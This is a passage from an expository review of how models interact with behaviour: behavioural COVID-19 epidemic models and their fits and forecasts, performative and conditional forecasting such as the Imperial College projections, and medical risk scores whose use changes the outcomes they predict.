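| Jakarta | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.14 | mobility (97.92%) | mobility |
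| London | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.18 | cautious group (95.42%) | mobility |
| Madrid | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.24 | cautious group (99.99%) | cautious group |
| New York | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.21 | mobility (98.97%) | mobility |
| Rio de Janeiro | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.52 | mobility (99.99%) | mobility |
| Santiago | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.32 | mobility (63.80%) | mobility |

The BIC, or *Bayesian information criterion*, penalises a model for each parameter that the modeller had to fit:

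BIC = k ln(n) − 2 ln(L),

where k is the number of fitted parameters, n is the number of data points and L is the likelihood, which measures how probable the fitted model makes the data. The model with the lowest BIC wins. A model's *weight* is exp(−BIC/2) divided by the sum of that quantity over all the models, and Gozzi and colleagues interpret it as the probability that the model is the best of the three. (Their paper sets L equal to the mean squared error, which would reward bad fits if taken literally. The published weights reward good fits, so this is presumably a slip in the printed formula.)

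The criterion favoured the mobility model in five places and the cautious-group model in four. The cautious-group model had the smaller fitting error in seven of the nine, but it lost in three of those (Gauteng, Jakarta and New York), probably because the criterion penalises extra parameters. Each extra parameter divides a model's odds by the square root of n, the number of data points. The cautious-group model has four behavioural parameters (r, a, g and b), and the mobility model has none because Google's figures count as data. If all four are fitted to 20 weeks of deaths, the penalty alone makes the odds 400 to 1 against the cautious-group model, before any difference in fit is counted.

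The penalty makes sense as a guard against overfitting, since nobody tuned Google's figures to match the deaths. But the cautious-group model has to explain when and why people became careful, while the mobility model takes a record of what they did as an exogenous input. A criterion that penalises parameters but not input data will tend to favour the mobility model, whether or not it explains the feedback better.

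Other measures ranked the models differently. Bayes factors favoured the cautious-group model in most places, although they depend heavily on the range of values allowed for each parameter. The other two models better reproduced the size and timing of the peak.

### Similar fits, different viruses

In Santiago, the mobility model and the cautious-group model fitted almost equally well and had similar BIC scores. But the mobility model estimated R0 at 4.20, while the cautious-group model estimated it at 1.87 and the death-response model at 1.77. The mobility model's 90% range starts at 3.96, far above the upper ends of the other two ranges, 2.04 and 1.97. In London, the three estimates were 2.54, 2.77 and 2.38, with overlapping ranges.

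The gap in Santiago makes a large difference to the estimated feedback effect. All three models use the same death rates by age, so their estimates of how many people caught the virus should be roughly the same. Their estimates differ on how many would have caught it if nobody had reacted. In a simple SEIR model without age groups or seasons, 98% of the population eventually catches a disease with an R0 of 4.20, compared with 76% for an R0 of 1.87 and 72% for 1.77. The estimated share of the population that avoided infection because of behaviour is therefore more than 20 percentage points higher in the mobility model than in the other two, even though all three use the same deaths as evidence.

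The squared mobility term may be responsible. If mobility falls by 40%, the model cuts contacts to 36% of their usual level (0.6 squared). If deaths keep rising anyway, the model can fit them only with a high R0. With an R0 of 4.20, each case still infects 1.5 others, but with an R0 of 1.87 it would infect only 0.7 and the wave would end. The other two models don't have this constraint, because their level of caution can be adjusted to fit the deaths.

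In some places, mobility and risky contact did not change together. In Bogotá and Gauteng, people moved about less from early 2020 in response to the global emergency, and the mobility model showed the epidemic shrinking by March or April, although cases and deaths went on to rise. Gozzi and colleagues also warn that researchers often know little about whose movements such data record, and that the data are poorer in low- and middle-income countries. The endogenous models, by contrast, have no independent record of what people did, so they can wrongly attribute the effects of a reporting error or a more contagious variant to a change in behaviour.

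In most of the nine places, the models did agree on the *effective reproduction number*, Rt, which is the number of people one case infects at time t, given behaviour and immunity at that time. Their estimates of Rt generally rose and fell together and dropped below 1 at about the same time. As in the simple SEIR model, the deaths did not determine how much of Rt was due to the virus and how much to behaviour.

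### Rivals that no death count can separate

Some rival models are equivalent, though they are described differently. *A systematic review of COVID-19 epidemic models with endogenous human behaviour* (D'Agnese, Melegaro and colleagues, 2026) examined 128 models. In 22 of them, a stock of public awareness, usually driven by the state of the epidemic, makes people more careful. D'Agnese and colleagues point out that these models, which seem to describe a psychological process, are equivalent to models in which behaviour simply depends on a summary of current or past infections. Even complete case and death counts could not favour one kind over the other.

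Reitenbach, Sartori and colleagues (2025), in *Coupled infectious disease and behavior dynamics*, suggest comparing theories by their *influence-response functions*, which describe how a person's behaviour depends on what other people do and on the state of the disease, leaving out the reasoning in between. They show that some theories with very different psychology imply similar functions, and so produce similar epidemics, while some that look alike imply quite different functions. An evaluator may therefore be able to estimate the function without settling the psychology. This helps less when the alternative being evaluated lies outside the conditions in the data, because two theories can agree at every death rate a population has lived through and still disagree about a death rate five times as high.

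A behavioural mechanism can also be real but have too small an effect on the data to detect. In *Estimating behavioural relaxation induced by COVID-19 vaccines*, Li, Gozzi and Perra (2025) looked for signs that people dropped their precautions once vaccination began in British Columbia, Lombardy, London and São Paulo. They compared a baseline model with four models of relaxation. In two, anyone still susceptible could relax, and in the other two only vaccinated people could. In one model of each pair, people relaxed and became cautious again at constant rates, and in the other these rates depended on vaccination and deaths.

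Adding relaxation reduced the error by 2–10% in three of the four regions, generally too little to justify the extra parameters. Li and colleagues conclude that at most a minority of people relaxed. But their baseline already adjusts contacts to mobility data and government policy. If vaccinated people went out more, the baseline already included some of that relaxation, and the four models could add only what the data had missed, such as people taking off their masks indoors. Survey evidence is also mixed. A survey across 16 European countries found that vaccinated people had 1.31 times as many contacts as unvaccinated people, while repeated surveys in France gave little support for a general relaxation.

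### Forecasts four weeks ahead

Forecasting is a harder test than fitting, because a model cannot be fitted to deaths that have not happened yet. Gozzi and colleagues fitted each model to the deaths up to a given week, forecast the next four weeks, moved forward a week and repeated the process. They scored the forecasts by the *weighted interval score*, which penalises a forecast for wide ranges and for recorded deaths outside them. They divided each score by that of a naive baseline, which predicts that deaths will stay at their latest level.

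The median relative score was 0.64 for the cautious-group model, 0.67 for the mobility model and 0.83 for the death-response model, where a score below 1 beats the baseline. Nearly 70% of the cautious-group model's forecasts beat the baseline, compared with 60% for the mobility model and 58% for the death-response model. The difference between 0.64 and 0.67 is statistically significant in the study's test, but successive forecasts share three of their four weeks, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would.

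The mobility model had a handicap in forecasting that it did not have in fitting, because future mobility is unknown. Gozzi and colleagues therefore assumed that contacts would stay at their last recorded level. This is often a decent guess over four weeks, and the mobility model still had the best median score in six of the nine places, though its lead over the cautious-group model was statistically significant in only three of them. The cautious-group model came first in the other three places, with a significant lead in each.

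The model that fit best did not always forecast best. In Chicago and London, the BIC favoured the cautious-group model but the mobility model forecast better, while in Gauteng it was the other way round. In Santiago, all three models beat the baseline, and the forecasts of the mobility and cautious-group models did not differ significantly. Models with R0 values of 4.20 and 1.87 therefore forecast about equally well, so the forecasts could not be used to determine which account of Santiago was right.

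### What averaging the models can do

An *ensemble* combines the forecasts of several models. Gozzi and colleagues built one that weighted the three models equally and another that gave more weight to models with a better record. Both beat the individual models in most cases, and the second was only slightly better than the first. Averaging helps because the models have different errors, some of which cancel out.

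Gozzi and colleagues suggest that ensembles might also give more reliable estimates of R0 and Rt. This seems reasonable for Rt, since the models mostly agree. Averaging the R0 estimates for Santiago would be a mistake. The average of 4.20, 1.87 and 1.77 is 2.61, which lies outside every model's 90% range. The errors are unlikely to cancel, because the estimates fall into two groups that reflect two ways of handling behaviour. Reporting all three values would be more informative, since their spread shows how much the estimated feedback effect depends on the choice of model.

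### Estimating incentives from four US states

Hong and colleagues tried to estimate why people complied. In their model, a share x of the population keeps its distance and transmission falls to β0(1 − x), where β0 varies with the season. The four payoff gaps described earlier determine whether x grows or shrinks. The payoffs shift gradually from one set to another as the infected share rises from zero to 5%.

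They applied this to the first year of COVID-19 in Texas, California, Arizona and Colorado. Since case counts depend on testing, they estimated infections from hospital numbers, assuming that 7% of infected people are in hospital nine days later. They estimated the payoff gaps from 90, 120 or 150 days of data and compared the forecasts with those of a seasonal SEIR model in which nobody complies. The table shows how including behaviour changed the median forecast error after 120 days of data.

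| State | 60-day forecast | 90-day forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | −34% | −50% |
| Arizona | −56% | −42% |
| California | −47% | −31% |
| Colorado | −5% | +6% |

In the first three states, the model without behaviour predicted a rapid decline and missed the next wave. But the comparison is somewhat unfair to that model. Both models take their disease parameters from published studies, so setting x to zero removes every parameter that Hong and colleagues fitted to the state's own epidemic. Some of the improvement may come simply from having four adjustable parameters. A seasonal SEIR model with a fitted transmission rate would have been harder to beat, as would the naive baseline that Gozzi and colleagues used.

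The result for Colorado depends on an assumption about seasonality. Hong and colleagues gave Colorado the strongest winter effect of the four states and set its peak at 20 December, compared with 20 February for Texas and Arizona. They describe these values as modelling choices that reflect climate. The assumed seasonality alone produces a second wave in Colorado, so little of that wave is left to attribute to behaviour. If they had assumed a weaker seasonal effect, behaviour might have seemed as important there as in Texas.

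The estimated incentives are less credible than the forecasts. In Texas, the estimated payoff gap for complying when everyone else complies and infections are high went from 1.30 to −0.21 to 0.53 as the data grew from 90 to 120 to 150 days. The sign of this gap determines whether people prefer to comply when others do or to leave compliance to others, so the inferred motives of Texans reversed twice as 60 days of data were added. In California, the 90-day estimate fell in one of the two regimes where the recovery test had failed, and the later estimates fell outside that regime.

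In Colorado the estimated gaps were around 100 times as large as in the other states. Hong and colleagues interpret this as faster adaptation, because larger gaps make people change their behaviour sooner. It seems more likely that the data could not determine the size of the gaps than that Coloradans changed their habits 100 times as fast as Texans. Once people adapt almost instantly, making them adapt twice as fast barely alters the infection curve. The combined size of the two gaps that apply when infections are high also fell by two thirds as the data grew from 90 to 150 days, which would be surprising if the gaps measured a stable trait of the population.

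### Why a good fit gave no warning

In the recovery test that Hong and colleagues ran on artificial data, the quality of the fit did not reveal which payoff estimates were wrong. The typical misfit was between 0.00056 and 0.00059 in all six scenarios, including the two where the estimated payoffs were badly wrong. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.0001, or one infection per 10,000 people, would leave a misfit of about that size even if every payoff were right. (The paper gives 0.0001 as the variance of the noise, but that would leave misfits about 100 times larger.) The wrong payoffs therefore reproduced the infections as closely as the noise allowed, and no better method of fitting could have ruled them out with those data.

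Gozzi and colleagues found no signs of practical non-identifiability in any of their three models within the ranges they explored, and their recovery tests went well. These results are compatible with the failures that Hong and colleagues found. Gozzi and colleagues fitted whole waves, whereas Hong and colleagues used 60 days of artificial data, and Osi and Ghaffarzadegan had already found that estimating behavioural parameters takes about one full wave of data. The failures in the Hong test also occurred only in epidemics where incentives never sustained compliance, so a test on other epidemics could easily miss them.

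Both tests also assume that the model's equations are correct. In Santiago, each model gave a fairly precise R0, but either the mobility model's estimate or both of the others must be wrong. A recovery test that generates data with one model and fits another to them would address this problem more directly. Pant and colleagues did this when they fitted the constant model to simulated epidemics that included behaviour.

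### Forecasts months ahead

Differences between models should be clearer in longer-range forecasts, because the public has more time to change its behaviour. Rahmandad and colleagues analysed 490,210 forecasts of US deaths, which 61 models had produced for one to 20 weeks ahead. The forecasts were made between April 2020 and March 2021 and collected by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

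At short range, ensembles and models that only extrapolate curves or use machine learning did better than ordinary compartmental models such as SEIR. Beyond four or five weeks, the ordinary compartmental models did better. Compartmental models with *state resetting* did best on average at both short and long range. In state resetting, the modeller adjusts the current numbers of exposed and infectious people to fit the latest data before forecasting. These are correlations, and teams that reset their models may also have been more skilled in other ways.

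IHME-CurveFit, one of the two most accurate models at long range, switched restrictions on when projected deaths passed eight per million people a day. It was the only model in the collection that Rahmandad and colleagues could confirm as having endogenous behaviour, so they could not test the value of feedback by comparing existing models. Instead, they built SEIRb and removed one feature at a time. The full model ranked second beyond five weeks and beat the median of all the models' forecasts. Without the behavioural response, it did worse than that median and most of the individual models. Another feature, resetting, stopped helping after about eight weeks.

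This is better evidence for feedback than a good forecast alone, because the two versions differ only in the behavioural response. But Rahmandad and colleagues built SEIRb after the events, with some knowledge of how the pandemic had gone. The states' epidemics also moved together, so a model that got the autumn wave of 2020 right would score well in dozens of places. And only the weather could change the transmission rate in the version without behaviour. The test shows that transmission has to respond to something, but a different response rule might have done just as well.

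The naive forecast of constant deaths also beat many of the 61 models. Rahmandad and colleagues attribute its success to feedback, in which the public's reaction to deaths keeps bringing Rt back towards 1, where deaths stay level. A forecast that leaves out behaviour can therefore succeed because people are responding to deaths.

### What fit and forecast can establish

A good fit to deaths is evidence that a model has the course of Rt about right. It is weak evidence of how much of that course is due to behaviour, and the fits in Santiago were compatible with two very different answers. A good forecast is evidence that the same factors kept driving Rt for a few more weeks and that the model captured their net effect. If removing the feedback makes a forecast worse, that is evidence that some feedback exists, but it does not establish the mechanism or its size.

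In the middle of a long rise, nearly any model that continues the trend will do well. Rahmandad and colleagues found signs that the advantage of compartmental models grows faster with forecast length when the forecast is made just after a peak or a dip. Forecasts made around these turns are therefore a stronger test of a behavioural model than forecasts averaged over all weeks.

Even so, an evaluator who wants to know the size of the feedback effect needs evidence about behaviour. While almost everyone in Santiago was still susceptible, risky contacts would have had to fall by 76% to stop infections growing under the mobility model's R0, or by 47% under the cautious-group model's. A survey of people's contacts there before and during the wave might have distinguished the two models, but another month of death counts probably would not have.

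## Epidemic forecasts that people act on

In most coupled models, including all those described so far, people react to the disease by reducing their contacts as deaths rise, and they never see a forecast. Users of an AI system react to its output, such as a risk score or a ranking, so a method that works for the first kind of feedback may not work for the second. Published epidemic forecasts involve both kinds, because their readers react to a model's output as well as to the disease.

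### Reacting to infections or to a forecast

Record and Pershing (2020), in *A note on the effects of epidemic forecasts on epidemic dynamics*, simulated both reactions with an SIR model, which is an SEIR model without the exposed state. The contact rate moves towards a target at an adjustable speed. In one version the target falls as current infections rise, and in the other it falls as the forecast peak rises. The simulated forecaster keeps recalculating the peak on the assumption that contacts will stay as they are. If S and I are shares of the population and ρ is the current value of β/γ, the standard formula is

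peak = S + I − (1 + ln(ρS))/ρ.

At the start of an epidemic with ρ at 2.5, almost nobody is infected, but the forecast is that 23% of the population will be infected at the peak. People who watch the forecast therefore have a reason to act much earlier than people who watch infections. If they then halve their contacts, ρ drops to 1.25 and the forecast peak drops to about 2%, which may persuade them to relax.

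With the parameters that Record and Pershing chose, a fast reaction to current infections lowered the peak by about 8%, and a fast reaction to the forecast lowered it by about 12%. The forecast also gave people more time to react. With a response time of about ten of the model's time units, reacting to infections came too late to help, but reacting to the forecast still gave most of the benefit. The forecast's feedback effect is therefore about 12% compared with a public that never reacts, but only about four percentage points compared with one that would have reacted to infections anyway.

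Record and Pershing also multiplied the forecast by factors from 0.4 to 1.6. Overestimates lowered the peak further and underestimates raised it, unless people reacted so slowly that the error made little difference.

These results all come from simulations. The percentages depend on the chosen parameters, and the result about overestimates follows from the assumption that a higher forecast always makes people more careful. Some evidence contradicts that assumption. *The role of collectivism, liberty, COVID fatigue, and fatalism in public support* cites a study by Akesson and colleagues in which people who thought COVID-19 more infectious were less willing to take precautions, perhaps because they thought infection unavoidable. In *Heterogeneous risk tolerance, in-groups, and epidemic waves*, Tovissodé and Baumgaertner (2024) simulated people who respond to the trend in new cases as well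 as to their level. These people took precautions earlier but also dropped them earlier, and the severity of the epidemic did not fall steadily as reactions grew stronger.

### The Imperial College projections

Imperial College London published the best-known forecast of the pandemic on 16 March 2020. In *Report 9*, Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020) simulated individuals who meet at home, at school, at work and in the wider community. They assumed an R0 of 2.4 and that 0.9% of infected people would die. They projected that, without control measures or spontaneous changes in behaviour, 510,000 people would die in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States, and demand for intensive care would peak at more than 30 times the supply.

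They also projected that the best combination of isolating cases, quarantining their households and protecting the over-70s would halve deaths in Britain, but that demand for intensive care would still reach eight times the surge capacity. They concluded that only *suppression*, pushing the reproduction number below 1, was viable, and that it might have to last until a vaccine arrived.

The government changed course the same day, which White (2021) calls "a sudden about face" in *How models change the world and what we should do about it*. In the United States, the White House coordinator Deborah Birx cited the analysis at a news conference, according to The Independent's *Coronavirus*.

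van Basshuysen, White and colleagues (2021), in *Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic*, argue that the model may have influenced the epidemic by three routes. One was scientific advice. On 9 March, the government's advisory group, SAGE, was still offering a range of measures from which ministers could choose. It first discussed the Imperial paper on 16 March, and two days later it made a single recommendation, to close schools. The philosopher Jonathan Birch suggests that a graph in the paper, which plotted demand for intensive care against capacity, may have shown some members the size of the gap for the first time. Policy was another route, since ministers adopted almost all of the recommended measures within days. The third was individual behaviour. People may have read about the projections and cut their contacts without waiting for orders, or interpreted the orders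 more strictly. van Basshuysen and colleagues call this last route speculative.

The third route can affect the model's own assumptions. Ferguson and colleagues assumed that half of households would comply with voluntary quarantine. If frightening projections raise compliance, publishing them changes one of the model's inputs.

### What could show the size of the influence

The report's effect on deaths is the difference between how many people died and how many would have died without it. That depends mostly on how much later the government would have acted. If infections double every five days, a three-day delay means about 1.5 times as many infections when restrictions begin, and a one-week delay means about 2.6 times as many. Minutes and interviews can show that advisers read the report and changed their advice, but they give only a rough idea of how much sooner the government acted because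 of it.

16 March is also an unreliable starting point, because Ferguson and colleagues write that their modelling had already informed policy "in recent weeks". Other groups were giving similar warnings, and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine (LSHTM) presented its own models to the government's advisers that month. If we compared Britain before and after the report, we would attribute to it the effects of the earlier modelling, the other groups' warnings and the news from Italian hospitals.

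People's responses to a forecast and to the disease itself can be hard to separate, which is a problem of identifiability. Suppose that contacts fall by *a* for each unit of prevalence and by *b* for each unit of forecast prevalence. If the forecast is always three times current prevalence, the data determine only *a* + 3*b*, so all values of *a* and *b* that give the same total fit equally well. Researchers can estimate *a* and *b* separately only if the forecast sometimes changes when prevalence does not, for instance because modellers correct an error or publish late. Van Basshuysen and colleagues add that people may not know whether the information that alarmed them came from a model.

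Experiments can create that variation. Padilla, Hosseinpour and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of COVID-19 forecast visualizations on pandemic risk perceptions*, showed 2,549 people the same mortality data in 34 different formats to see how the format affected their sense of risk. *Information, partisanship, and preferences in a pandemic* describes an experiment that randomly assigned 5,009 American adults to one of nine conditions resembling pandemic news. However, a change in people's beliefs may not change how much contact they have with others. *Narrative visualizations* describes a design that comes closer to measuring contact. Researchers varied how they presented COVID-19 risk just before Thanksgiving 2020, then asked participants a few weeks later whether their plans had changed.

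Experiments of this kind can estimate how individual readers respond, but not how a national government does. They also miss the infections that one reader's caution prevents in other people. A stronger design would release local forecasts in randomly chosen regions and record contacts between people in all regions. The measured response could then replace the assumed one in a model like Record and Pershing's. This design would still reveal little about how a national government responds, because each country has only one.

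### When a published forecast can come true

A forecaster could try to allow for the public's reaction. Grunberg and Modigliani, and Simon in his work on election forecasts, showed in 1954 when this is possible, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a short version of the argument. Let ŷ be the published forecast and R(ŷ) the outcome that follows, both numbers from 0 to 1. (R here is a response function, not a reproduction number.) A forecast comes true if R(ŷ) = ŷ. The difference R(ŷ) − ŷ cannot be negative when the forecast is 0 or positive when it is 1. If R is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps, the difference must therefore be zero for at least one forecast from 0 to 1, and that forecast comes true.

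Suppose there is an 80% chance that hospitals will overflow if nobody expects it, and that each percentage point of risk in the published forecast lowers that chance by 0.6 of a point. If the forecast is ŷ, the actual chance is then R(ŷ) = 0.8 − 0.6ŷ. A forecaster who ignores the reaction and publishes 80% will see the chance fall to 32%. A forecast of 50% would be correct, because the chance after people react would also be 50%. To find that number, the forecaster must know how strongly people react, and parameters like this often can't be determined from epidemic data until a wave has passed.

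Continuity can fail when officials act on a threshold. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, imagine officials who impose social distancing only if the forecast chance of many COVID-19 cases exceeds one half. There will be few cases with distancing and many without it. The true chance of many cases is therefore zero after a forecast of 80%, because officials act, but 100% after a forecast of 30%, because they don't. No forecast ŷ is right, because the true chance R jumps from 1 to 0 at one half without ever equalling ŷ.

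A forecaster who tossed a coin to choose between forecasting 50% and 51% would be about right on average, since half the forecasts would lead to action. Perdomo's proof that accurate social prediction is always possible relies on a similarly weak standard, accuracy averaged over many predictions, so it does not conflict with the example. Such a forecast would be of little use to officials deciding what to do this week.

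### Forecasting each action separately

Boeken and colleagues solve the problem by having the forecaster publish two numbers, the chance of many cases if officials act (0%) and the chance if they do not (100%). Officials choose to act, few cases follow, and both numbers are correct. The forecast still affects the outcome, but only through the action officials choose, and neither number depends on that choice.

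In general, the method works if the forecast makes no further difference to the outcome once the action is known. Boeken and colleagues prove that when a forecaster knows only which variables can affect which, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist if and only if this condition holds.

A forecast that is conditional on the policy can fail in two ways that are likely in an epidemic. First, the public may read the forecast too. If the forecast for keeping schools open is alarming enough, parents may keep their children at home, and there will be fewer infections with schools open than forecast. This is the third route that van Basshuysen and colleagues describe. The forecaster could also condition on the public's contacts, but these are harder to observe than a school closure, and officials can't set them directly.

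The other failure arises when officials have information that the forecaster lacks. If they close schools after a mild forecast, they have probably seen worrying reports from hospitals, but if they close them after an alarming forecast, they may be reacting to the forecast itself. The chance of many cases given that schools close therefore again depends on the forecast.

Boeken and colleagues mention the simpler option of forecasting only over periods too short for a new response to affect the outcome. This protects accuracy, but the forecast then comes too late for people to prevent what it predicts.

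Conditional forecasts create a new difficulty for scoring, because nobody observes the outcome of the action not taken. In an example that Boeken and colleagues adapt from earlier work, a decision-maker picks whichever of two actions has the better forecast. Suppose hospitals have a 50% chance of coping under policy A and a 25% chance under policy B. An honest forecaster reports both figures, officials choose A, and the expected squared error is 0.25. A dishonest forecaster reports 20% for A and 25% for B, so officials choose B. The expected squared error falls to 0.19, because an outcome with a 25% chance is easier to predict than one with a 50% chance. The dishonest forecaster scores better by steering officials to the worse policy, and nobody can check the false figure for A against data.

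This resembles the steering that lowers performative risk in machine learning. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules cannot rule it out in general. One remedy is to subtract an estimate of the unavoidable error from the score. For an event with probability p, that error is p(1 − p). Both forecasters in the example then score zero, so dishonesty no longer gives an advantage, but neither does honesty about A. Rewarding honesty about A requires officials to choose each action some of the time, whatever the forecast. Estimating the error also requires at least two observed outcomes for every action taken, and a country usually goes through a given wave only once.

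### Scoring scenarios that mostly never happen

Comparisons of forecasts with later data are fairly rare even without this difficulty. Hong and colleagues cite a 2024 review of COVID-19 models with endogenous behaviour, in which 68% of studies fitted their models to data but only 25% checked forecasts against what happened. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) is the largest attempt to score conditional projections. Between February 2021 and November 2022, the hub released 14 rounds of projections of cases, hospital admissions and deaths, for three months to a year ahead. Each round had four scenarios, which usually combined two assumptions about one uncertainty, such as high or low vaccine uptake, with two about another.

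A projection can miss because its scenario did not happen or because the model was wrong about what would happen under that scenario. Howerton and colleagues evaluated the two separately. For 14 of the 19 uncertain quantities they could check, the true value fell between the two values the scenarios assumed. In seven of the 14 rounds of projections, new variants that the scenarios had not anticipated made the scenarios out of date, on average 22 weeks in.

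To evaluate the models, they discarded the weeks after an unanticipated variant became dominant. From the remaining weeks they kept the scenario or scenarios closest to what had happened, judging by vaccination and the properties of variants. This left 292 weeks, and 31% of all combinations of scenario and week. They scored only these, using the weighted interval score. For an interval from l to u that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, and an observed value o, the score is

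(u − l) + (2/α) × (the distance by which o falls outside the interval).

A 95% interval of 100 to 300 deaths scores 200 if the outcome falls inside it. If 320 people die, it scores 200 + 40 × 20 = 1,000. The weighted score combines the scores of 11 such intervals with the error of the median, and lower is better.

In the selected weeks, the hub's ensemble beat a naive forecast of no change by 39% to 58%, depending on the outcome. It did worse than an ensemble of ordinary forecasts made four weeks ahead, which had more recent data for most of the period. Its 95% intervals contained the true value about 79% of the time, compared with roughly 40% for a typical single model. It anticipated only 24% of rises.

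Choosing the scenarios afterwards favours the projections, as Howerton and colleagues acknowledge, because an ordinary forecaster doesn't get four attempts. If the models were sound, the scenarios closest to reality should also have scored best, but they did in only 24 of 42 comparisons. In the other 18, a projection with less realistic assumptions or from discarded weeks did at least as well, sometimes probably because two errors cancelled out. Howerton and colleagues suggest rerunning the models with the vaccination rates and variants that occurred, which would remove the mismatch between the scenarios and reality.

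For the study of feedback, the most important gap in the evaluation is behaviour. Several early rounds included scenarios for restrictions and people's compliance with them, but Howerton and colleagues could not find data good enough to tell which scenarios had come closest to the truth, so they treated them all as realistic. The evaluation is most informative about vaccines and variants, and provides very little evidence on whether the models represented people's responses correctly.

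It also leaves open whether the projections were good guides to action. Officials who used the hub's work to decide whom to offer a booster needed to know the difference between the scenarios with and without the booster, but only one of those scenarios can happen. A model whose projections are 20% too high in both scenarios still gets the relative benefit right. Accuracy in the scenario that happened is not enough, because the same model may be badly wrong about the other one. Howerton and colleagues did not try to score these differences.

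### Accuracy and usefulness

The Imperial report's projection of 510,000 deaths in Britain was conditional on nobody doing anything. As van Basshuysen and colleagues point out, critics who compared it with the much lower number recorded in the first wave were therefore not testing its accuracy. The projection was also not strictly self-defeating, because the report influenced which of its scenarios came closest to reality.

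They think evaluators should also give a model credit for changing the course of an epidemic. They compare it to a doctor who warns a patient that he will probably have a heart attack unless he stops smoking. If he stops and stays well, the warning has succeeded. But they reject building models to have a desired effect, and insist that "there should be no wishful modelling".

The hospital example shows why a forecaster might be tempted to overstate the danger. Publishing a forecast of 80% lowers the risk to 32%, while publishing the accurate forecast of 50% lowers it only to 50%. A forecaster can get the same benefit honestly by publishing "80% if nobody changes their behaviour", provided that readers respond to it as they would to a plain 80%. Overstating the danger works only while people believe the forecasts. Record and Pershing note that trust builds up over a sequence of forecasts,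 and van Basshuysen and colleagues suggest that disputes over the Imperial projections may have made ministers more reluctant to follow modelling advice in autumn 2020.

Accuracy alone is also a poor goal because a forecast can come true by causing a bad outcome. Góis, Mofakhami and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design*, study a game in which a group avoids disaster only if enough members give something up to cooperate. Suppose 50 of 100 people must cooperate, and everyone trusts a public forecast of who will. If the forecast names 70 cooperators, nobody's contribution seems necessary, so nobody cooperates. If the next forecast copies that behaviour and names none, one person's effort would be futile, so again nobody cooperates. This second forecast is perfectly accurate, but the group fails to avoid disaster. A forecast naming exactly 50 cooperators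 would also have come true, and the group would have avoided disaster. Góis and colleagues prove that in large groups of this kind, repeated retraining for accuracy almost always ends with no cooperation. Real people do not calculate so exactly, but the example is enough to show that two equally accurate forecasts can have very different consequences.

However, a forecast's usefulness is harder to measure than its accuracy, and easier to claim. When a forecast disaster does not happen, the forecast may have prevented it or may have been wrong, and an evaluator cannot tell which from the outcome alone. An evaluator can test the projection for the policy that officials chose, and can check the assumptions behind the other projections against later data. For the Imperial report, these assumptions include R0 and the death rate.

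Subtracting the recorded deaths from 510,000 does not give the number of lives saved by the report or by the lockdown. The 510,000 figure assumes no spontaneous change in behaviour, an assumption that Ferguson and colleagues called unlikely. Many people would have stayed at home without a lockdown, and many would have done so without the report, so a fair estimate of either effect needs an alternative in which people still react to the disease.

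## Risk scores that trigger treatment or help

An epidemic forecast covers a whole country, which goes through each wave only once. A risk score gives a separate forecast for each patient or pupil, and the response is specific, such as a drug or extra tutoring. This makes the feedback effect easier to measure, but an evaluator who checks only the score's accuracy can still badly misjudge that effect.

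### A score that looks wrong because it worked

Suppose 1,000 patients each have a 40% risk of a heart attack without treatment. A hospital treats everyone who scores above 30% with a drug that halves the risk. The score correctly puts every patient at 40%, so they all get the drug, and 200 have heart attacks instead of the predicted 400. The score helped to prevent the other 200, but it appears to overstate the risk by a factor of two.

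Developers often retrain a score that no longer matches outcomes. The recent data show a risk of 20%, so the retrained score is 20%, below the threshold. The hospital stops giving the drug, and 400 of the next 1,000 patients have heart attacks. Retraining again returns the score to 40%. A hospital that retrains after every 1,000 patients will average 300 heart attacks per 1,000, compared with 200 if it had kept the original score.

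No single score can be accurate here, because any score above 30% leads to a risk of 20% and any other score leads to a risk of 40%. As with epidemic forecasts that officials act on, the solution is a conditional forecast, which here gives a risk of 40% without the drug and 20% with it. But the hospital needs untreated patients to keep the 40% estimate up to date, and its rule has left no patients untreated.

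*Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (Chen, Sjoding and Wiens, 2025) explains why a risk score is hard to evaluate when a fixed threshold decides who is treated. If chance played some part in who got treatment, an evaluator could give extra weight to the untreated patients who most resemble the treated ones, but a fixed threshold leaves no such patients. A randomised trial of the treatment solves this, because its control group shows the risk that the score was meant to predict. Chen and colleagues use the treated group too, reweighting it with estimates of each patient's untreated risk and of the treatment's effect. In their tests, this was better at picking the more accurate of two models than using the control group alone. This method measures how well a score predicts untreated risk, not whether using the score helps patients.

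The more people a risk score helps, the less its developer can learn about them. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies this trade-off using German employment records and risk scores that decide which unemployed people get job training. It proves limits on how far a model's error in the whole population can differ from its error in the sample used to fit it. These limits become looser as the scores send more people to job training, but they cover the worst case, so the actual difference may grow much less.

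### A score that looks right while it does harm

Doctors sometimes withhold treatment from patients with a poor prognosis because the treatment is scarce or hard to bear. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical medical centre that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer. The centre predicts six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate and reserves radiotherapy for patients with slow-growing tumours, who tend to live longer. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withdraws it from the patients who would benefit.

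Suppose there are 500 patients of each kind, and that with radiotherapy 60% of the slow group and 40% of the fast group survive for six months. Without it, survival in the fast group drops to 20%, so 100 more patients die within six months under the new policy.

Evaluators often judge a score by its AUC (area under the curve), which measures *discrimination*, or how well the score ranks people. Here, the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. Random guessing would give 0.5. The AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the policy has widened the gap between the two groups.

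van Amsterdam and colleagues work out when this happens. They assume that there are two groups, that everyone or no one got the treatment before, and that the score now decides which group gets it. Only one group's treatment changes, so a change in the AUC shows whether that group's outcomes have moved towards the other group's or away from them. The table shows what this means for patients.

| Who gets treatment under the score | Who got it before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
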